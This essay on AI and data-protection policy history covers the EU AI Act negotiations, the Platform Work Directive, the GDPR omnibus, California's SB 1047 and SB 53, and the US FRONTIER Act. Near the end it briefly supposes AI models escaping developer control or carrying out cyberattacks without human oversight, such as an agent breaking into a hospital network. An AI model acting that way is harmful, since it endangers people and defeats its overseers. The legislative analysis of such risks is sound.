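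The groups called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional". They argued that the danger of a system depends partly on where and how someone uses it, so legislators cannot determine it in advance. The Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list only within the eight areas, and could not add to the bans. Most duties fell on developers, although much of the harm comes from deployers. The Act also left important details to European standards organisations, which the groups described as opaque private bodies dominated by industry. The Commission expected each country to need only between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision.

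Even so, the statement's nine demands would have kept the design and added rights, bans and duties for deployers. That was probably realistic, since even the data protection authorities accepted the basic approach, but it meant that every gain would depend on whether a system counted as high-risk.

### Reclaim Your Face

Some of the same groups were already campaigning against face recognition in public places. In January 2021 the European Commission registered their European citizens' initiative for a permanent ban on uses of biometric data that could lead to mass surveillance. If a million people sign such a petition, the Commission must respond, but it does not have to legislate.

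The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that the campaign had refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which all six successful initiatives had used.

The petition failed badly but was more useful for organising, bringing together 76 organisations from 20 member states, including football supporters, Roma and Sinti rights groups and a trade union federation. Groups in the network also campaigned nationally. Serbia's government withdrew a draft law in September 2021 that would have legalised mass biometric video surveillance, and Portugal's withdrew a similar proposal. Germany's incoming coalition government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public. After complaints from groups in the campaign, the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview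 AI €20 million.

The EDPB and EDPS had taken up the cause in June 2021, calling for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public by their faces, gait, voices, keystrokes or other biological and behavioural signals, in any context. The Commission had proposed to ban only live identification by police, with exceptions. The authorities also wanted a ban on using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation. They had an interest of their own on at least one point, since they asked legislators to put data protection authorities in charge of the Act.

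Parliament also called for a ban, in a non-binding report in October 2021, and by May 2022 both MEPs leading on the Act, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, supported one. The campaign claims credit for these developments and for getting a ban into the Commission's draft. The claim about the MEPs is more convincing, because both declared their support after meetings with campaigners and an open letter from 53 organisations. But the regulators' opinion was also available to them, and it is hard to say whether that or the campaign mattered more.

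### What the coalition won and lost

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment by deployers | None | Nearly all high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance |
| Right to explanation | None | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Public register | Developers | Developers and public bodies that use the systems | The same, but police and migration entries are not public |
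| Live face recognition in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Predicting who will offend | Allowed as high-risk | Banned if based on profiling | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Developers can exempt a listed system | No | Yes, after notifying an authority | Yes, if they document and register it |
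| National security | Only military uses exempt | Only military uses exempt | Exempt |

**Impact assessments** are the coalition's clearest gain. The groups asked for them in 2021, Parliament adopted the idea in 2023, and it stayed in the law after the trilogue. MEPs may have had other reasons, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, but the groups had put their demand in writing well before MEPs acted on it.

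Article 27 is narrower than what the coalition demanded. It would require the bank in the example to assess its use of credit scores, but not a private employer that screens job applicants. In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), Jakubowska, Noori, Hakobyan and other members of the coalition compared the Act with their demands. They found that deployers must list the risks to people but need not judge whether those risks are acceptable. Negotiators dropped a requirement to consult outsiders, including the people affected, in the last stages of negotiation.

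**The right to explanation** in Article 86 came from Parliament too. Cotogni points out that it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, not only fully automated ones. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to explanation. Since the CJEU found such a right in the GDPR in 2025, Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the decision using a score.

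Enforcement under the final Act is weaker than the coalition wanted. It wanted public interest organisations to be able to trigger an investigation by complaining. The Act lets any "natural or legal person" complain, which should include an NGO, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

**The register** changed less. The Commission's proposed public database, filled in by developers, would have shown which systems were on sale but not who was using them. The final Act also requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems. Private organisations do not have to register theirs, so a job applicant cannot look up which employers use a given tool.

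The coalition's main loss to industry was Article 6(3), which lets developers exempt their own systems from the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft, every system for a listed use was high-risk. The governments in the Council then proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament, usually the coalition's ally, proposed letting developers declare that a system posed no significant risk, with an authority having three months to object. In September 2023, 118 organisations asked legislators to restore the original text. Their statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), blamed lobbying by large technology companies. The final law kept an exemption and dropped the three-month check.

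Jakubowska and colleagues called the outcome "a self-regulatory exercise", which slightly overstates it, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A credit bureau therefore cannot exempt its scores, nor can a developer exempt software that ranks job applicants by their personal data. Developers must also register the systems they exempt, a duty that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 simplified but kept. These rules are stricter than New York City's hiring law, but EU developers still make the first judgement about their own products, and overstretched authorities may rarely check those judgements.

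The European Disability Forum got part of what it wanted, because developers of high-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements. Migrants' groups got the least, although 163 organisations had backed a further statement on people on the move in December 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2022). Jakubowska and colleagues concluded that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration control, and that the EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply.

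### The December 2023 trilogue

Most of the losses on policing and migration came from the Council. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, of the journalists' group Investigate Europe, obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. Their article, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025), shows which governments asked for what:

- France insisted in November 2022 on excluding security and defence "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported it.
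- In late November 2023 France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes for which police could use live face recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of the ban.
- Spain called predictive policing an important tool. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also opposed a complete ban.
- Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted wider bans on emotion recognition, software that claims to read people's feelings.

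Spain held the Council presidency and so led the negotiations for the governments. It already used predictive policing software and wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections.

The final trilogue began on 6 December and lasted more than 36 hours, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023). The negotiators settled the separate rules for general-purpose AI models early on. An official who was there said they did not start on the prohibitions until six in the morning, after a night of talks.

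The news site netzpolitik.org published the Council's proposed text. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning reports that Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time. Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the social democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain, also supported them. Benifei opposed them, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands.

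On most of the bans the final text is closer to the Council's position than to Parliament's:

- Police may use live face recognition to search for certain victims, prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, and find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. The Council's text had listed 19. Each use needs prior authorisation, except in urgent cases.
- Police may search recorded video for suspects and convicted people. Parliament had wanted a judge's permission for this and the Council only a notification, so the rule is a compromise.
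- The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, as the Council had proposed.
- Early reports suggested that Parliament had won a ban on sorting people by race, religion or politics from biometric data, but the final wording exempts law enforcement.

The ban on predicting crime has the same weakness as Article 22 of the GDPR. The ban applies only when police software assesses someone "solely" on the basis of profiling or personality traits, so police can use the software to support an officer's assessment. It also covers only predictions about individuals, not neighbourhoods.

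The national security exemption is broader than any of these exceptions because it removes a system from the Act altogether, even when a private company runs it. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could use it to put AI surveillance on political protests. Anton Ekker, the lawyer in the SyRI and Uber cases, told them he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because other laws still protect fundamental rights. He is right that leaving a use out of the AI Act does not make it legal, and the SyRI claimants won without the Act. But they won years after officials started using the system, whereas the Act was meant to stop harmful systems before anyone had to sue.

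Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch has already tried to use the bans, asking the EU in *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* to enforce the Act over a Hungarian law that allows face recognition at prohibited events such as Pride marches.

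### The Platform Work Directive

Over almost the same period, the EU negotiated a law on people who work through apps. The Council estimates that there are more than 28 million of them. The Platform Work Directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives them firmer protection against automated decisions than either the GDPR or the AI Act.

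The directive covers systems that "take or support" significant decisions about workers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, with no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation.

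Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while workers are off duty, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union or a strike. These bans have none of the exceptions in the AI Act's list of prohibitions.

Unions and other worker representatives also help enforce the rules. Platforms must give them detailed information about the systems, including the main factors behind decisions and their relative weight, and involve them in an evaluation at least every two years. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives. Representatives can bring cases, and courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential.

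The directive requires a person to close the account but does not say how carefully that person must examine the case. The rights to reasons and review do not cover self-employed people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation, which may exclude some drivers.

Unions had an institutional advantage over NGOs because the Commission must consult unions and employers before it proposes social policy laws. Directive (EU) 2024/2831 rests on the treaty articles on social policy and data protection, so the Commission consulted them in two rounds in 2021. The AI Act coalition had no such guaranteed role and spent much of its effort trying to change a design the Commission had already chosen.

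The law was also easier to write because it covered a defined group of workers. The directive applies to everyone who works through a platform that uses automated monitoring or decisions. It does not require anyone to classify the software by risk, so companies have no classification to contest. Legislators could give new powers to existing worker representatives, whereas people refused loans or visas have no organisation that could inspect the software on their behalf.

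But the opponents also differed, and this may explain as much. The directive restricts private platforms, not the police or border guards. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition fits either explanation, since it survived for workers and students, who are defined groups, but not for people facing the police. Platforms and several governments also concentrated their opposition on a different part of the directive, the presumption that platform workers are employees. The unions did worse on that part. The Commission had proposed common EU criteria for employment, but the final text leaves the test to national law.

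Data protection authorities will enforce the rules on automated management, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there are no rulings or fines yet to show whether the firmer wording protects workers better.

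## 2025 to 2026: attempts to loosen the European rules

Less than ten years after the EU adopted the GDPR, governments began to loosen its limits on automated decisions. Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed changing the EU's version. Digital rights groups that had spent years trying to strengthen the rule now had to defend it.

### Britain's new default

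Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let software alone make significant decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

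Before the change, a British bank that used software to refuse a €5,000 loan had to show that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by the applicant's explicit consent. It can now rely on its legitimate interests. The applicant can still complain that the bank left out a safeguard, but she can no longer argue that a person should have made the original decision.

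The Act also wrote part of the regulators' guidance into law by treating a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". However, ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group, opposed the change. It had also fought a very similar text in the previous Conservative government's bill, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Liberal Democrat peers tabled amendments in the House of Lords. Ministers promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions but kept the new default. The restriction on sensitive data was in the bill from the start, so it was not a concession.

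The EU could have put pressure on Britain, since the Commission decides whether companies may send personal data there without extra safeguards. The Commission renewed that permission in December 2025, after the Act had passed.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was to "get rid of regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

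The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22(1) with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it falls under one of the three existing exceptions, for contracts, legal authority and explicit consent. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* described this as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

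The new wording alone would probably have changed less than these critics feared. A rule that allows something only in three cases still forbids it in every other case. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so a bank would still have had to show that one of the three cases applied. But courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they might have read conditions on a permission more broadly. Individuals would also have lost a right that they can now cite by name.

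The change to the contract exception was more serious. The Commission wanted a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, if the bank's branch staff already handle similar loans, a regulator can ask why they could not have handled this one, and the bank needs a good answer. Under the proposal, the bank could have called that question irrelevant, and the applicant or the regulator would have needed some other reason why the automated refusal was unnecessary. The proposal would also have given a stronger defence under the contract exception to a platform like Uber, which the Dutch regulator fined in August 2026 for suspending drivers automatically. The platform would still have had to give drivers human review on request.

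In a separate amendment, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people used the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also proposed a lower burden of proof for companies that called a request excessive. The drivers who sued Uber and Ola had used access requests to get evidence of whether software had blocked them. Under the amendment, a company could have argued that such requests served a lawsuit or a pay dispute and had little to do with data protection.

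### The case for simplification

Business groups welcomed the change to the contract exception because they consider the current rule unclear. A person could in principle decide any loan or job application, so the exception would be useless if the possibility of a human decision always ruled out automation. The groups wanted the law to confirm that a company may automate a decision that an employee could have taken.

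This is a fair criticism of the word "necessary", which the GDPR does not define. However, the regulators' guidelines already accept that a large volume of applications can justify automation, so the exception has some use. The Commission could have written that guidance into the law, but it instead removed the comparison with a human decision, even for a bank with few applicants and idle staff.

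The wider argument was about cost and growth. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission wanted to clarify and harmonise the rules to boost innovation while keeping the core of the GDPR intact. For example, companies would have had to report fewer data breaches, and one EU list of high-risk uses of data would have replaced 27 national ones.

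EDRi replied that many of the amendments, which the Commission had presented as support for small firms, would mostly help companies with large data operations. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, so governments had no tested estimate of who would gain or lose. Many governments complained about this throughout the negotiations. The lack of an assessment hurt the reformers more than the defenders of the existing rules, because the reformers were asking for change.

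### How the Council changed the text

The EDPB and the EDPS, the EU's data protection bodies, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal in the second week of February 2026. On 20 February Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* records that Cyprus had deleted the whole amendment to Article 22 and its recital. EDRi's advice on Article 22 was to "reject any reopening".

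Governments reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, presents a new text on Article 22 "as demanded by several delegations". The new text kept the prohibition and the individual right, but recital 38 again provided that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made that decision.

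Cyprus kept this approach in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June. Under the recital, a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The bank would have to compare one scoring program with another, but not with decisions made by its own staff.

| Text | Basic rule | Does it matter that a person could have decided? |
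|---|---|---|
| GDPR as it stands | Prohibition with three exceptions | Yes, as regulators read "necessary" |
| British law since February 2026 | Permission with safeguards, except for sensitive data | No |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission if one of three conditions applies | No |
| Council draft, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | Yes, as before |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Prohibition with three exceptions | No, under recital 38 |

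The defenders therefore saved the structure of Article 22 in the Council's drafts but lost ground on the part that would affect more cases. Recital 38 revived a deleted provision on the contract exception. Recitals are not binding, but a court could use this one to interpret the vague word "necessary". In a June 2026 letter published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads (2026), NGOs including Bits of Freedom asked governments to "prevent risky recitals from reviving deleted provisions".

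The access right followed a similar course. The June draft dropped the Commission's test of whether a request served data protection purposes, and a company would have to demonstrate an "abusive intention". But Cyprus added an example of abuse to the recital: using a right "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A court might limit this to people who try to sabotage a trial, but a company facing a driver's lawsuit would surely argue for a wider reading.

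Governments did not agree a common position until 21 October, under Ireland's presidency. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It also lets companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to a right to object.

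The Council's drafts disappointed business. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish business confederation, called them a step in entirely the wrong direction. Commissioner Michael McGrath blamed governments for weakening the GDPR reform, according to Agence Europe's *Michael McGrath criticises EU27's lack of ambition on simplification*. Truth on the Market complained that much of what remained of the reform had moved into recitals and guidance, and that the Council would strengthen the EDPB.

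### The campaign to keep the rules

The campaign relied mainly on detailed legal commentary, with both noyb and EDRi analysing the proposal line by line. EDRi's 26-page position paper ranks the amendments by how much damage they would do to the GDPR, starting with the definition of personal data. For each article in the Council's first draft, EDRi set out what had changed and what governments should do next, and it supplied replacement wording for some. On access requests, it proposed a sentence that officials could copy into a national position, stating that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory.

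Unions, consumer groups and other NGOs joined in. EDRi also warned in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* that the package could make working conditions "more automated, more opaque and less contestable". In the autumn, noyb's *KI* attacked a leaked Irish paper on AI training as a plan for the "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

In Parliament, the committees on civil liberties (LIBE) and industry (ITRE) share the lead, and their joint draft report came out on 25 June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* had described an earlier leak that similarly favoured stronger privacy protection and less relief for companies. The draft report leaves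 out some issues because the political groups disagreed on them.

MEPs have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Campaigners have ranked them publicly, as LobbyPlag rated amendments to the draft GDPR, and a coalition issued another letter on 19 November 2026. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue can start only after that. The heads of government had asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, so the GDPR amendments will miss that deadline.

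It is unclear how much of the Council's retreat the campaign caused. EDRi credited civil society along with academics and regulators, and Cyprus acknowledged using the regulators' joint opinion for its second compromise. But the Council also deleted the one proposal that Rudl says NGOs had welcomed, which would have let people refuse tracking once in their browser instead of on every website. Germany and France had opposed it because they feared for European businesses. In a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), Cyprus attributed the deletion partly to a lack of evidence about economic effects and fundamental rights. The same note cites the missing impact assessment as an obstacle to changing basic GDPR concepts. Governments' caution about untested changes explains this deletion as well as the changes NGOs wanted, whereas NGO pressure explains only the changes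 they wanted. The campaign probably helped most by giving cautious governments specific legal objections.

### The AI omnibus passed in eight months

The Commission had proposed its amendments to the AI Act separately, on the same day as the GDPR changes. On 2 June 2026 Parliament's two lead committees approved the negotiators' deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved the deal two weeks later.

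The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed duties include the impact assessments that the coalition had won from Parliament. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, so MEPs who voted for it could point to at least one new protection.

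The Commission and business supported both proposals, and largely the same organisations opposed them. The strength of the two sides therefore does not explain why one passed in eight months while the other is still in negotiation a year later.

The timetable explains some of it. The high-risk duties had a fixed start date in August 2026, and the technical standards for meeting them were late. Without a change, the duties would have begun with no agreed way to meet them. The GDPR had no such deadline, and if negotiators fail to agree, Article 22 stays as it is. Heads of government also gave the AI changes priority, asking for a deal by July.

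The request to change Article 22 was also larger than the request to delay the AI Act. MEPs could vote to postpone the Act's duties and still say that they supported them, but a vote for the Commission's version of Article 22 would have been a vote to weaken a right that people already had.

The most important difference was probably that the GDPR was already in use. By 2026 regulators had been enforcing Article 22 for eight years, the CJEU had interpreted it, and borrowers and drivers had relied on it. Regulators had an interest in defending their own reading of the article, and companies had paid to comply with it. Nobody had yet enforced the AI Act's high-risk duties or used them to win a case. Colorado's legislators had likewise found it easy to replace their 2024 act before it took effect.

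Still, the GDPR's defence has lasted longer partly because the negotiations have been slower. Parliament has yet to vote, and a closed trilogue will follow, the stage where the strict version of the profiling rule disappeared in 2015. Even if MEPs insist on keeping the prohibition, they could accept recital 38 as a harmless clarification and so give companies most of what they wanted from the contract exception.

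## 2023 to 2026: the campaigns for laws on catastrophic AI risk

The AI omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit software, but not its duties for developers of the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025. A newer campaign had pushed for the developer duties, led by people who worried more about AI causing mass deaths or escaping human control than about unfair decisions.

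### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use. A language model that can draft letters, write code and answer chemistry questions has no single intended use, so its developer would have had few duties.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover such general-purpose systems. The governments in the Council took up the subject in late 2021. In December 2022 they adopted a position that extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones and left the Commission to work out the details. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier.

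In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer announced a pause. In April the two MEPs leading on the Act and ten colleagues answered with a letter promising rules for very powerful AI. Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties on the developers of all "foundation models".

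FLI probably had some influence, since it opposed exempting general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. But MEPs would have noticed ChatGPT without an NGO's help, and other groups made the same demand. The AI Now Institute, which is more concerned with discrimination and corporate power than with extinction, also argued against an exemption in April 2023.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the American developers, had lobbied against the rules, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The three governments said the EU should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They had reason to worry about Europe's few contenders, but their proposal would also have freed OpenAI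 and Google from the binding duties.

The December trilogue kept binding duties and reserved the heavier ones for a few models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. No developer needs permission to release a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to adapt its Act to generative models.

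The three governments did get the instrument they preferred, a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a risk framework, tests models against it and sends reports to the Commission. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made it optional over the objections of rights groups, and the final code did not restore it to the compulsory list.

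OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission could not fine developers for breaching the underlying duties until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which went much further than the EU's rules. Its sponsors included the youth group Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of AI companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then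 judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models could be just as dangerous.

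That cannot have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The two bills differed mainly in the duties they imposed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | Not required |
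| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

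Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. The final law was consistent with the advice of experts whom Newsom had appointed around the time of the veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

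New York's RAISE Act was cut back in a similar way after legislators passed it. The version they passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million, though the law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a small oversight office. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described Hochul as trying to turn the RAISE Act into a version of SB 53. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency bill on the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

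The campaigners therefore won requirements for companies to publish and report, but lost the provisions that would have let a state stop a release. The requirements they won were the least burdensome for the companies, several of which were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes publication compulsory and lets California's attorney general penalise a company that breaks its own framework.

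The best case for SB 53 is that it gives legislators information they can use later. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state should make companies disclose evidence and give officials the power to check it. They also think California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about incidents. Some contributors to the paper have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped lead the expert report that recommended it and now works at Anthropic.

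### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, before most of these state laws existed, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The ban, which did not become law, would have covered New York City's hiring law and Colorado's 2024 act as well as any law on frontier developers.

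Senate rules allow only provisions that concern the budget in such a bill, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition of federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors and more than 140 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, and child-safety groups, unions, musicians and AI safety groups lobbied against it.

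The outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, whose concerns were children and the music industry. She agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, that shortened the ban and exempted some state laws. Transformer's editor responded by writing that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", according to the publication's article *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Less than a day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

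The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. Safety groups were part of the winning side, but the senator who decided the matter was not motivated by catastrophic risk. The vote preserved states' power to legislate but created no protections.

### The executive order

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). When that failed too, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a team to contest state AI laws, and it withheld part of the broadband money from states whose rules were deemed "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

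An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its force depends on lawsuits and money. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name, and the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against that act shortly before Colorado replaced it. SB 53, however, took effect on schedule in January 2026. The administration opposed anti-discrimination rules in themselves, and it had less to attack in SB 53, which mostly required companies to publish documents.

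Industry argued for a single national rule mainly on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The count of bills is better evidence of a burden, though most of those bills did not concern frontier models.

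### Congress changes its mind about preemption

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington after the announcement, most visibly among Trump officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months.

The first large bill to follow was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined twice-yearly audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

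Safety advocates had mixed views of the draft. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed but considered it harmful overall because of the freeze. According to ArcaMax, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on loss of control but opposed the freeze, citing state laws on child safety and consumer protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers.

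On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

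- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention".
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The second condition resembles the test in Article 22 and may cause the same trouble. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the developer could point to an employee who was nominally supervising it, and a regulator would have to find out what that employee actually did. The third condition may cover some of these cases, but only those in which the model evaded control.

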